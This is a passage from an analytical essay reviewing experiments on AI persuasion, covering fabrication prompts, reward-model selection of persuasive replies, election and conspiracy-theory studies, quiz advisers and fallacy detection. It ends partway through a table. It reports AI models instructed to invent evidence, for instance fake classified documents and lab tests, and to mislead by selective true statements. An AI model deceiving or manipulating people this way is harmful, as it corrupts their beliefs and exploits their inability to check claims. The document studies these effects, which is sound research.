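One comparison in the *Levers* experiments seems to test directly whether accuracy matters. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information, and compared the results with those from the same model under the ordinary information prompt. With the fabrication prompt, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = .157).

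The lack of a reliable difference might look like evidence that people don't care whether claims are true. But the instruction hardly changed how many were true. In a conversation with ten claims, a rise of 2.51 percentage points turns about a quarter of one claim from true to false. Suppose people recognised every false claim and ignored it, while each true claim moved them 0.30 points. The extra fabrication would then have reduced persuasion by

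10 × 0.0251 × 0.30 ≈ 0.08 points.

The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 around the measured difference. Therefore, even if the audience had checked every fact perfectly, the experiment could not have distinguished the result from zero.

A more generous assumption leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the model had an effect of 10 points, all of it due to true claims, and 80% of its claims were true. A fall of 2.51 percentage points in accuracy would then reduce the effect by 10 × 2.51/80 ≈ 0.3 points. Accuracy would have had to fall by about 12 percentage points, nearly five times as much as it did, to give a good chance of detecting the reduction.

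The table above shows a larger change in accuracy, in the opposite direction. Training the Llama models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations made their claims 4.89 points more accurate, but persuasion rose by only 0.26 points. Before this training, the models' persuasive effect was about 7.3 points. If true claims had produced all of that effect, and about three-quarters of claims were true, the improvement in accuracy should have added roughly 0.5 points. The 95% interval for the measured gain in persuasion, about −0.2 to 0.7, includes both this prediction and zero. The training may also have changed the models' tone or the number of claims they made.

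Hackenburg and colleagues treat the result from the fabrication group as only some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes models persuasive, not a cause. Given the top of the interval, the instruction is unlikely to have increased persuasion by more than about 0.3 points. But the model mostly failed to fabricate more, so the result is weak evidence about how persuasive more fabrication would be.

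Even a much larger difference in accuracy would need careful interpretation. A listener can respond to a falsehood only if something reveals it, such as her own knowledge or an implausible number. If an invented figure persuades her as much as a real one, her change of mind does not depend on the figure's accuracy. But she may still be reasoning well about what the figure would show if it were true, and a plainly irrelevant figure would have convinced her less.

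### Adjusting for the total number of claims

The researchers also looked for an effect of inaccuracy across all their conditions. Conditions with more false claims usually had more claims of every kind, so they used a regression that included both numbers:

attitude change = a + b × (total claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

An accurate claim adds only to the total, so the regression credits it with *b* points. An inaccurate claim adds to both numbers and gets *b* + *c*. If *b* is 0.30, three values of *c* are especially informative:

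| Value of *c* | Effect of a true claim | Effect of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

*c* was not significantly above zero in any of the three studies, so the researchers found no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

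The absence of a significantly positive *c* is reassuring for anyone who feared that lying gives a model a special advantage, but it doesn't show that people respond to accuracy. For that, *c* would have to be below zero. If *c* were exactly zero, a false claim would persuade just as well as a true one, and a model that ran out of true claims could continue with false ones without becoming less persuasive. The 2026 results from Hackenburg and colleagues point in this direction, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

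Both results are correlations. Nobody randomly assigned claims to be true or false, and the false claims may have differed from the true ones in other ways. A model that has already used the familiar facts may add obscure or surprising claims, which are more likely to be both wrong and new to the listener. Such claims could persuade because they are new, even if people gave some weight to how believable they were.

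### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

The 2.32-point gain in the Llama models came from using a *reward model* to choose among draft replies at each turn. The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each would be.

Using a reward model to select replies automates the pretesting of argument strength. The earlier conversations serve as the pilot sample, and the reward model applies what it learned from them to new replies. As when a pilot group ranks messages, the selection is based on the same outcome that the experiment then measures. The method's success shows that persuasiveness is partly predictable, but the 2.32 points cannot be read as an effect of argument quality, because the high-scoring replies may or may not have contained better reasons.

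The selected replies added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for 1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points, or about 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough because the figure of 0.30 comes from the comparison of prompts, but it suggests that the reward model was mostly selecting for something other than the number of claims, perhaps more relevant evidence, clearer explanations, a warmer tone or more pressure.

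It did not favour accuracy, which fell slightly. A developer who rewarded a model for changing minds could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful. The effect on commercial models was smaller, about 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter as much.

### Models without facts

Removing the facts altogether makes a much larger difference than asking a model to fabricate a few more. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI systems argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The standard prompt asked for a respectful, fact-based case. The no-facts prompt banned specific facts about the candidates' qualifications and policies, as well as critical thinking and "reason-based persuasion strategies".

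A model given the second prompt could offer little except analogies and encouragement. In one sample, it compared Mark Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and to a gardener tending the economy. The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's candidate on a 100-point scale.

| Candidate the AI supported | Standard prompt | No facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.55 | 2.01 |
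| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.24 | 1.90 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.17 | 0.40 |

After the standard conversations, the preferences of people who had talked to an AI supporting one candidate differed by about 10 points from those of people who had talked to an AI supporting the other, adjusting for their initial preferences. The no-facts prompt reduced this gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. In Poland, telling the AI not to tailor its messages to the listener reduced the gap by only 16%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI argued for Nawrocki without facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent, perhaps because the lack of facts made them wonder whether there was a better case for him.

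This comparison keeps the position the same while making the reasons much worse, so it comes closer to testing argument quality than a comparison of model sizes does. Friendly conversation alone cannot explain most of the persuasion. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so they had little reason to treat its support for a candidate as evidence in itself.

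But the no-facts prompt removed more than facts. Lin and colleagues had two language models classify the conversations and found that the AI also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer likely objections. And a conversation without facts contains neither good evidence nor anything that resembles it, so people who weighed each fact and people who were merely impressed by a large number of them would both have been persuaded less.

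In the standard conversations in Poland, the AI's statements for Nawrocki scored about 6 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale than its statements for Trzaskowski, yet it was almost equally persuasive for both candidates. The accuracy gap fits a wider pattern that *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes, in which chatbots are less accurate when they support right-wing positions. The similar persuasion is weak evidence that accuracy makes no difference, because the two sets of statements supported different candidates. There may have been better true arguments for Nawrocki that people had not heard before, and these could have made up for the false ones.

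## Arguing for conspiracy theories with and without false claims

Conspiracy theories provide a clearer test of whether accuracy matters than election candidates do. A model can usually make an honest case for any candidate, but most conspiracy theories have little good evidence behind them, so a model that isn't allowed to invent evidence has much less to work with. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it.

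### For and against

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Popular choices included the assassination of President Kennedy and the origins of COVID-19. The researchers kept only people who put the theory's probability between 25% and 75%, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. The AI responded to the participant's own description of the theory. A typical conversation in the first three studies lasted five to six minutes.

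The first study used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organisation, had trained to refuse almost no requests. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The prompt in both studies asked for the most compelling case possible and allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study also used the ordinary GPT-4o, but with an instruction to be truthful. The table shows how far average belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

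| Study | Model | Evidence | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | May invent | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Ordinary GPT-4o | Must be truthful | +4.55 | about −11 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model promoted conspiracy theories almost as effectively as the altered one. In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them. The two effects differed by about 1.5 points in the first study (95% interval roughly −1 to 4). This interval is too wide to establish that the effects are the same, which would take an equivalence test, but it rules out a large advantage for debunking.

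People in the first study also rated the AI's arguments as better when it promoted a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against one (3.84), even though a larger share of the claims in favour were false. If accuracy is the standard of quality, people gave the higher rating to the worse arguments.

The two groups heard cases for opposite conclusions, and much else differed besides accuracy, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to truth, or even prefer falsehood. People said they had learned more new information from the AI that promoted a theory (6.15 against 5.14 on a 10-point scale), perhaps because they already knew the official account. They also found it more collaborative. Since they had picked theories that seemed partly credible to them, an AI that argued for the theory confirmed their suspicions, while an AI that debunked it told them they had been too credulous.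 Any of these differences could have made up for a loss of accuracy.

Arguing for a conspiracy theory does not always mean arguing for something false. Governments and companies have sometimes conspired, and some participants chose the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains unsettled. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims that deserve little credence, which is reasonable on average but not for every conversation.

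The fourth study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 on 1,272 people, with each developer's usual safeguards in place. These newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues then pooled all four studies, keeping only the conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side. In this pooled data, people rated the AI that debunked conspiracy theories more highly than the AI that promoted them. People in the first two studies had preferred the AI that promoted them, but that preference does not hold generally.

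The main analysis of the fourth study includes participants whose model refused to promote the theory, so a small average effect could mean that a model was unpersuasive or that it was persuasive but often refused. The study's prompts also allowed all four models to invent evidence, so the results for models required to tell the truth come only from GPT-4o.

### The same theory without the inventions

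Comparing the second and third studies is more informative, because the AI argues for conspiracy theories in both. The researchers removed permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. AI models then checked the claims supporting the assigned side, usually 10 to 20 per conversation, much as in the *Levers* experiments. The share of claims that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. This drop of 16.9 percentage points is about seven times the change that Hackenburg and colleagues achieved by telling a model to fabricate.

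The persuasive effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. If accuracy is the standard, the truthful version is the strong one, and the quality effect is

4.55 − 11.9 = −7.35.

The more accurate arguments persuaded people less. If people had recognised and ignored the false claims, removing them would not have made the AI less persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to account for a good deal of its persuasiveness.

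This differs from what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political issues, where false claims seemed about as persuasive as true ones. The difference is probably due to the subject. A model arguing about rail nationalisation gains little by inventing evidence because there is plenty of true evidence for either side, whereas there is almost none that the government secretly sprays chemicals from aircraft. One participant in the first study initially gave that theory a 49% chance of being true. The AI cited classified documents and independent laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminium in the air, and the participant's estimate rose to 99%.

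Real documents of that kind would be an excellent reason to believe the theory. Without the invented evidence, the case looked weaker and persuaded people less, as it should have if they were weighing the evidence as it appeared to them. A negative quality effect can therefore come from people who respond to reasons but cannot tell which ones are real.

Costello and colleagues observe that when the AI must be truthful, debunking conspiracy theories persuades much more than promoting them, which gives truth an advantage. That is good news about which beliefs such an AI would spread. But the advantage comes from a limit on what the AI could say, so it does not show that listeners could detect falsehoods.

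An AI that argues against conspiracy theories is much less persuasive without evidence, as AIs were in the Canadian and Polish election experiments. *Just the facts*, by three of the same researchers, tested eight versions of a debunking conversation on 1,297 people. Debunking still worked when the AI was concise, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when people knew it was trying to change their minds. It failed only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. That failure is hard to explain if people were responding mainly to the AI's manner, but it does not show whether the evidence had to be true.

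The comparison between the second and third studies has a weakness that *Just the facts* avoids, because the researchers recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to a prompt. The average participant was 59 in the second study and 48 in the third, and younger people may be harder to convince of conspiracy theories. Debunking worked about equally well in both samples, so the younger one was not harder to persuade in general, but it may still have been harder to persuade with conspiratorial arguments. Costello and colleagues label the third study exploratory because they did not preregister it separately, although they settled on the new instruction before collecting any data.

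The instruction may also have changed more than the accuracy of the claims. The two sets of conversations were about equally long, at around 1,250 words, but a model that must be truthful may hedge more or describe the evidence as inconclusive. Some of the 7.35 points could come from this change of tone.

### When the AI did not argue for the theory

In 14.8% of the truthful conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues reviewed 60 such conversations and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information. These conversations reduced belief by about 14 points, roughly as much as deliberate debunking did.

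They also account for a large part of the overall result. Among the conversations in which the AI did argue for the theory, 64% of the original effect remained, or about 0.64 × 11.9 ≈ 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives

(0.852 × 7.6) + (0.148 × −14) ≈ 6.5 − 2.1 = 4.4,

which is close to the reported 4.55. If the AI had argued for the theory every time and always achieved 7.6 points, the instruction would have cost it only 4.3 points instead of 7.35. About two-fifths of the fall therefore comes from one conversation in seven, in which people heard a case for the opposite conclusion. That part of the fall reveals nothing about how people respond to weaker support for the same conclusion.

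Dropping those conversations and using the 64% makes the groups less comparable. The AI probably gave up most often on the theories with the least genuine evidence, since a truthful model would struggle to defend them. The remaining conversations would then mostly be about the theories that are easiest to defend honestly, while the second study still includes the weakest theories, because a model that could lie was able to argue for them.

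The 64% therefore probably overstates how well honest arguments would have worked across all the theories. If the AI had persisted with the other 14.8% and persuaded nobody, the average effect would have been 0.852 × 7.6 ≈ 6.5 points, or about 55% of the original. The effect would have been smaller still if honest arguments for those theories had lowered people's belief in them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Their AI argued for true or false answers to reasoning questions and sometimes conceded to the participant, almost always when its answer was false. They note that excluding these conversations is "not neutral", because the AI may have conceded to people who understood the question too well to be misled. Removing those people would make the AI's arguments for false answers look more persuasive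 than they are.

Costello and colleagues have a partial solution. They used the AI's first substantive reply to judge whether it complied, so nothing a participant said later could affect the classification. This also let them estimate whether the AI would have promoted the theories of people in the debunking group if asked. When they compared only people whose theories the truthful AI would promote, debunking was still more persuasive, by about 3 points. Researchers could use the same method to compare truthful and untruthful arguments by finding the people in the second study whose theories a truthful AI would have agreed to promote.

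### Misleading people with true statements

The AI increased belief in conspiracy theories even when it was truthful. Costello and colleagues suggest it did this by *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy had probably killed President Kennedy. This sounds like strong evidence, but the committee relied heavily on a police sound recording, and in 1982 a panel of scientists found that the supposed gunshots on it came about a minute after the assassination. Someone who mentions only the committee's conclusion would therefore mislead people without saying anything false.

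True claims can make a false conclusion seem well supported if the speaker leaves out the evidence against it. Suppose ten independent facts bear on a theory. Three favour it, and each of these is twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true. The other seven count against it, and each is twice as likely to turn up if the theory is false. Someone who starts at 50% and learns all ten facts should reach odds of 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, which is a probability of about 6%. If she hears only the three favourable facts and takes them for all the evidence, she will reach odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. A fact-checker who scores one claim at a time would give full marks in both cases, because every claim is true.

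Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in favour of a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.12 in the third. A model that was free to lie but mostly didn't was almost as persuasive as the average model in the same study, so promoting a conspiracy theory does not require many false claims.

These figures also make it harder to explain why the truthful AI was less persuasive. If removing false claims were all that mattered, the most accurate conversations in the second study should have had an effect of about 5 points, like those in the third, but their effect was more than twice as large. People in these conversations may have chosen theories with unusually good evidence, so the model could argue for them without inventing any. Or the instruction to be truthful may have discouraged paltering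 as well as lying, by making the model supply the context that a selective case leaves out. An accuracy score for individual claims cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Models may palter mainly when they cannot lie. Jones and colleagues let their persuaders make false claims and looked for conversations containing statements that were misleading but true. They found many, but only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained such statements without outright falsehoods. The human judges often disagreed about what counted as misleading, so the true number is uncertain. A developer who trains a model not to make false claims may therefore see more paltering, which will be harder to measure than false claims.

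The truthful study offers weak evidence that people respond to how well a set of true facts supports a conclusion. Claims for and against the theories were about equally accurate, but the case against was more persuasive, even after the researchers matched the theories. This may be because an honest debunker usually has more and better facts to choose from, but the two sides argued for opposite conclusions, so the difference could have other causes.

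### Very large changes of mind and corrections

Debunking was more likely to produce large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 8% of those who heard a case for the theory. Small shifts were more common when the AI promoted a theory, which persuaded many people that it might be true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon the theory almost completely.

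We would expect this pattern if debunkers sometimes had decisive evidence. A single fact can refute a claim about where someone was on a given day, but a suggestive document seldom proves a plot. The scale may also explain part of the difference, because the debunking group started at about 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Costello and colleagues also noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

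For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used fabricated information and talked to a second AI that had the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by about 18 points in the first study and 15 in the second, leaving people slightly more sceptical than when they started.

Reasons could evidently still change their new beliefs. But if the correction had only withdrawn the false evidence, belief would have returned to its starting point. The correction also supplied new evidence against the theory and revealed that the first AI had set out to mislead. People may have rejected the theory because the evidence for it had been discredited, or because they were annoyed at having been deceived. They may also have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

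### Quiz questions with known answers

Quiz questions avoid the problem that some conspiracy theories might be true. The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had 354 people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They earned money for correct answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned Claude to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Some questions were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and others asked for short-term forecasts, which the researchers could score later. Another 180 people took the quiz alone.

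People chose the answer that Claude recommended 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. This looks like a huge advantage for truth, but most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. The people who took the quiz alone provide a baseline:

| Claude argued for | Chose that answer when alone | Chose it after talking to Claude | Gain |
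|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2% | 82.4% | 12.2 |
| The wrong answer | 29.8% | 44.9% | 15.1 |

The last column shows a slightly larger effect when Claude was wrong, but Claude also had more people to win over in that case, because 70.2% would otherwise have answered correctly. In net terms, Claude corrected 41% of the people who would have been wrong (12.2/29.8) and misled 22% of those who would have been right (15.1/70.2). By that measure, it was nearly twice as persuasive when it was right. The results of a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, were ambiguous in the same way, with a gain of 8.3 points for right answers and 17.5 for wrong ones.

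Neither measure shows whether truth helps persuasion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high baseline left less room for improvement. The proportional measure has a different flaw, since it compares people who didn't know the answer with people who mostly did. People who already know that Canberra is the capital will resist even a good argument for Sydney because of that knowledge.

That knowledge also helped people judge Claude. With each of the ten questions, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, but not reliably less likely when it argued for right ones. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice less often. This may be partly because better-informed people are more likely to have this experience and are harder to mislead throughout.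 But it also fits the idea that people trust an AI less after catching it in an error.

Jones and colleagues measured people's confidence before each conversation, which helps separate knowledge from general stubbornness. They combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and had no track record that would reveal whether it was right. Among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the AI persuaded about 82% whether it was right or wrong. Among people who were 90% confident, it talked 77% out of a wrong answer but only 60% out of a right one.

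Confidence therefore gave people little protection unless they were also correct, presumably because those who were correct knew something that conflicted with the AI's argument. True answers also seemed to be more persuasive than false ones only when the AI had to give reasons. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, and they followed true and false hints about equally often. In conversation, participants accepted true answers much more often than false ones (81% against 48%). Each AI in these conversations had been either always right or always wrong, so its record may have contributed to the difference, although participants received no feedback that would have revealed that record.

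### Accuracy as a standard of quality

Using accuracy to measure argument strength avoids the circularity of pretesting, because whether a document exists does not depend on whether anybody finds it convincing. Researchers can also score accuracy cheaply, even with tens of thousands of claims to check. And they can vary the accuracy of arguments for the same conclusion, as Costello and colleagues did.

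However, accuracy scores miss both irrelevant claims and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A more serious problem is that listeners often have no way of knowing whether a claim is true. Suppose a real laboratory report and an invented one persuade people equally. People may be ignoring the evidence and responding to the AI's confident tone, or they may be examining the evidence carefully but lack the information that would expose the forgery. The quality effect is zero in both cases, even though the AI has bypassed people's reason only in the first.

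Giving people the missing information is one way to tell these groups apart, since it should make little difference to people who were ignoring the evidence. Jones and colleagues did this by telling some people the correct answer after each question. Among those people, an AI that had argued for wrong answers on the first four questions persuaded 61% on the fifth, compared with 95% for an AI that had been right each time. Without this feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. People discounted the AI's advice once they could see it had been wrong, but not nearly enough.

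Information about the AI's purpose may also help. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively. Some people also learned which side the AI was on. Such a warning is useful against paltering, because someone who knows she is hearing only the favourable facts can allow for those left out. It could also make people dismiss true claims, so people who are persuaded less are not necessarily judging better.

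Together with the corrections and the resistance of people who knew the right answer, these results make lack of information the better explanation for much of the insensitivity to accuracy. It is probably not the whole explanation, because even with feedback, on questions where they were unsure, most people still followed a fluent argument from an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four.

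A person who is deceived by a model's competent forgery may have reasoned faultlessly. Teaching her to think more carefully would achieve little, so the remedy is to stop the model from forging evidence or to make its claims easier to check. Accuracy is therefore a good standard for judging what a persuader does, but a poor one for judging how well a listener reasons, unless she can detect the error. To test her reasoning, an experimenter needs arguments whose faults are visible in the text, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence given.

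## Whether readers notice fallacies and are less persuaded by them

Unlike invented evidence, flaws in an argument's logic are visible in the text itself. Suppose two messages claim that the residents of a town like its new bus route. One cites a survey of 800 residents chosen at random, and the other cites two of the author's neighbours. A reader can see which message supports the claim better without knowing anything about the town. If the two persuade her equally, missing information can't be the reason. The experimenter also doesn't need a pilot sample to tell which argument is stronger, so the test avoids the circularity of the student-exam experiments.

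People object to fallacies, at least when the fallacies are obvious or someone has asked them to judge the reasoning. It is less certain whether fallacies also change what people believe, because most studies collected ratings of the arguments but did not measure belief.

### Validity and fallacies

Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "All licensed taxis are insured, and this car is a licensed taxi, so it is insured" is valid. "All licensed taxis are insured, and this car is insured, so it is a licensed taxi" is invalid, because private cars can have insurance too. A valid argument can have false premises, since validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

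A *fallacy* is a common type of bad argument, usually one that resembles a good argument. Four types come up often in research on persuasion:

| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Hasty generalisation | Two of my neighbours love the bus route, so the whole town does. |
| Appeal to the majority | Most people think the bridge is unsafe, so it is unsafe. |
| Slippery slope | If pupils can retake one test, soon nobody will study and the school will have to close. |
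| Circular argument | This newspaper is reliable, because you can trust what it prints. |

An experimenter who defines an argument's quality as its validity will put some arguments in the wrong group. The circular argument is valid because its premise repeats its conclusion in other words, but it gives nobody a reason to trust the newspaper. The survey of 800 residents is good evidence, even though an argument based on it is not valid, because even a random sample can mislead.

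### Lay judgements of obvious fallacies

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005), in *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*, asked whether people without training object to fallacies. They work in pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a way of settling a disagreement and fallacies as moves that break the rules for doing so. Dutch secondary-school pupils read about 40 short dialogues in which one person states a view, another questions it, and the first gives a reason. The pupils rated how reasonable the last move was, from 1 to 7. The researchers neither asked them to look for fallacies nor defined "reasonable" for them.

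| Fallacy | Example | Fallacious reasons | Sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to consequences | The sun will never burn up, because life on Earth would then be impossible | 2.64 | 5.03 |
| Appeal to the majority | Amsterdam has the most crime in the country, because everybody says so | 2.77 | 5.02 |
| Slippery slope | If you drop chewing gum, the streets will eventually be too filthy to walk in safely | 3.31 | 4.97 |
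| False analogy | Football should change its rules to please spectators, because companies change products to please customers | 3.41 | 5.02 |

The pupils rated every type of fallacy below the midpoint of 4 and the sound reasons well above it. Garssen's *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* reports the same result, that people consistently judge clear violations to be unreasonable, as the main conclusion of the larger project the three researchers completed in 2009.

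Van Eemeren and colleagues made each fallacy as obvious as they could, because they wanted to know what people think of fallacies, not how well people spot them. They also used different topics for the fallacious and the sound dialogues, so the pupils' opinions of the conclusions could have affected their ratings. For example, one sound counterpart to the slippery slope about chewing gum was an argument against getting a tattoo.

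The project itself found evidence of such an influence. *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways* (2010), a critical discussion of the 2009 results, notes that people judged a fallacy more leniently when they agreed with what it supported. It also describes the dialogues as conspicuously simple and predicts that people will apply the rules less reliably to realistic texts. If so, readers will be worst at resisting a bad argument from an AI system when they already agree with its conclusion.

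### Comments with human and AI labels

In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used more realistic arguments and varied who had supposedly written them. They chose 48 news articles on fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights, and found a fallacious and a sound reader comment for each. Each of the 505 American participants rated the logical accuracy of comments on 32 articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments were fallacious. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five author labels, which appeared on every comment that person read.

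Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label, but the ratings of fallacious comments depended heavily on it:

| Label | Fallacious comments | Gap below sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 1.4 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.3 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.2 |
| Human | 3.35 | 0.5 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.5 |

Readers who thought an AI had written the comments were almost as sensitive to quality as readers who saw no label. They gave sound comments the usual rating and still rated flawed ones lower. So if an experiment tells people they are talking to an AI and finds no effect of argument quality, the label is unlikely to be the cause.

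A human label removed about two-thirds of the gap. When AI systems pose as people, for example on social media, their readers may therefore be much less critical than participants who know they are reading AI text. People using AI assistance wrote all the comments in the experiment, so the differences come from the labels, not the writing.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the human label added almost a full point to the bad arguments and nothing to the good ones. Simple trust in human authors doesn't explain this well. Hahn, Harris and Corner, who study argument using probability theory, find that a source's reliability multiplies the strength of what it says, so a reliable source should add most to a good argument. The participants may instead have checked comments labeled as human less carefully. Those who saw either of the two mainly human labels finished in about 25 minutes instead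 of 28.

Some fallacies were harder to notice than others. Participants gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, which present two options as the only ones. They were more critical of slippery slopes and appeals to the majority. They were almost as confident about fallacious comments (3.86 out of 5) as about sound ones (3.90), so they seldom felt unsure when they missed a flaw.

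The language models were no better than people at telling sound comments from fallacious ones, which matters to researchers who want to use a model to judge quality. The labels had little effect on the ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these models rated sound comments only 0.7 to 1.2 points above fallacious ones, compared with 1.4 points for human readers who saw no label.

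The human figures probably overstate what readers notice in ordinary life. Participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, they had to judge the logic of every comment, and half of the comments were flawed. When the Nijmegen researchers asked students only for their thoughts about an article, hardly any mentioned a flaw in the evidence. The gap of 1.3 points under the AI label therefore shows what people can detect when they are looking for flaws. Nahar and colleagues also matched the comments by article but not by position, so some participants may have rated a comment lower because they disagreed with it.

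### Fallacies with emotional language

A persuader can also try to distract readers from a flaw. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotion to fallacious arguments from educational websites. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people are keeping them. A model added a description of ferrets darting playfully around a room, which made the argument more charming but no stronger.

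In a preliminary check of 200 rewritten arguments, 89% still contained the original fallacy. Chen and colleagues then dropped the rewriting method that most often damaged the reasoning, so the proportion was probably higher in the main study, which used 200 original arguments and 800 rewritten ones. Three people read each argument, labelled it with one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was.

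The researchers measured how well people named the fallacies with an *F1 score*, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose that 40 arguments are circular and that readers call 30 arguments circular, of which 20 really are. Their *precision* is 20/30, or 0.67, because two-thirds of the arguments they called circular were. Their *recall* is 20/40, or 0.5, because they found half of the circular arguments. F1 is

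2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.5 / (0.67 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

Readers' average score across the types of fallacy was 0.56 out of a possible 1 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional ones, which is 14.5% lower.

However, readers still called 86% of the emotional arguments fallacious, compared with 91% of the originals. Much of the fall in F1 therefore came from readers naming the wrong fallacy, and a reader can resist a flawed argument without knowing what the flaw is called.

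Emotional language made the arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, probably because it hid few of the fallacies, not because missing a fallacy has little effect on persuasion. People rated an argument about one standard deviation more convincing when they saw no fallacy in it than when they saw one. Emotional language made them miss the fallacy in about 5 more arguments out of every 100, which should raise the average rating by roughly 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations, close to the observed rise.

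That calculation assumes that noticing a fallacy makes an argument less convincing. The influence may also run the other way, since someone who finds an argument convincing has less reason to look for mistakes in it. It is also unclear why people who felt fear were worse at naming fallacies (0.28) than people who felt no emotion (0.44). Fear may have interfered with their reasoning, or the frightening arguments may have contained fallacies that were harder to name. Because every argument in the study was fallacious, Chen and colleagues could not measure a quality effect.

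### Beliefs about news headlines

Someone can call an argument illogical and still come to believe its conclusion, for instance because they trust the AI that gave it. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is especially useful evidence because it measured belief. Its 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the 23,840 ratings were of news headlines, judged by 589 participants, and the rest were of trivia.

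The AI's verdict was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. When the verdict was wrong, the explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. According to the researchers' regression, people who saw a wrong verdict rated false headlines 2.39 without an explanation and 2.64 with one, and rated true headlines 2.61 without an explanation and 2.36 with one.

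To score validity, each researcher broke the headlines and explanations down into premises and conclusions, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was correct, and invalid if its truth had no bearing on the verdict. The regression implies these average ratings:

| Headline | AI's verdict | Valid explanation | Invalid explanation | Difference |
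|---|---|---|---|---|
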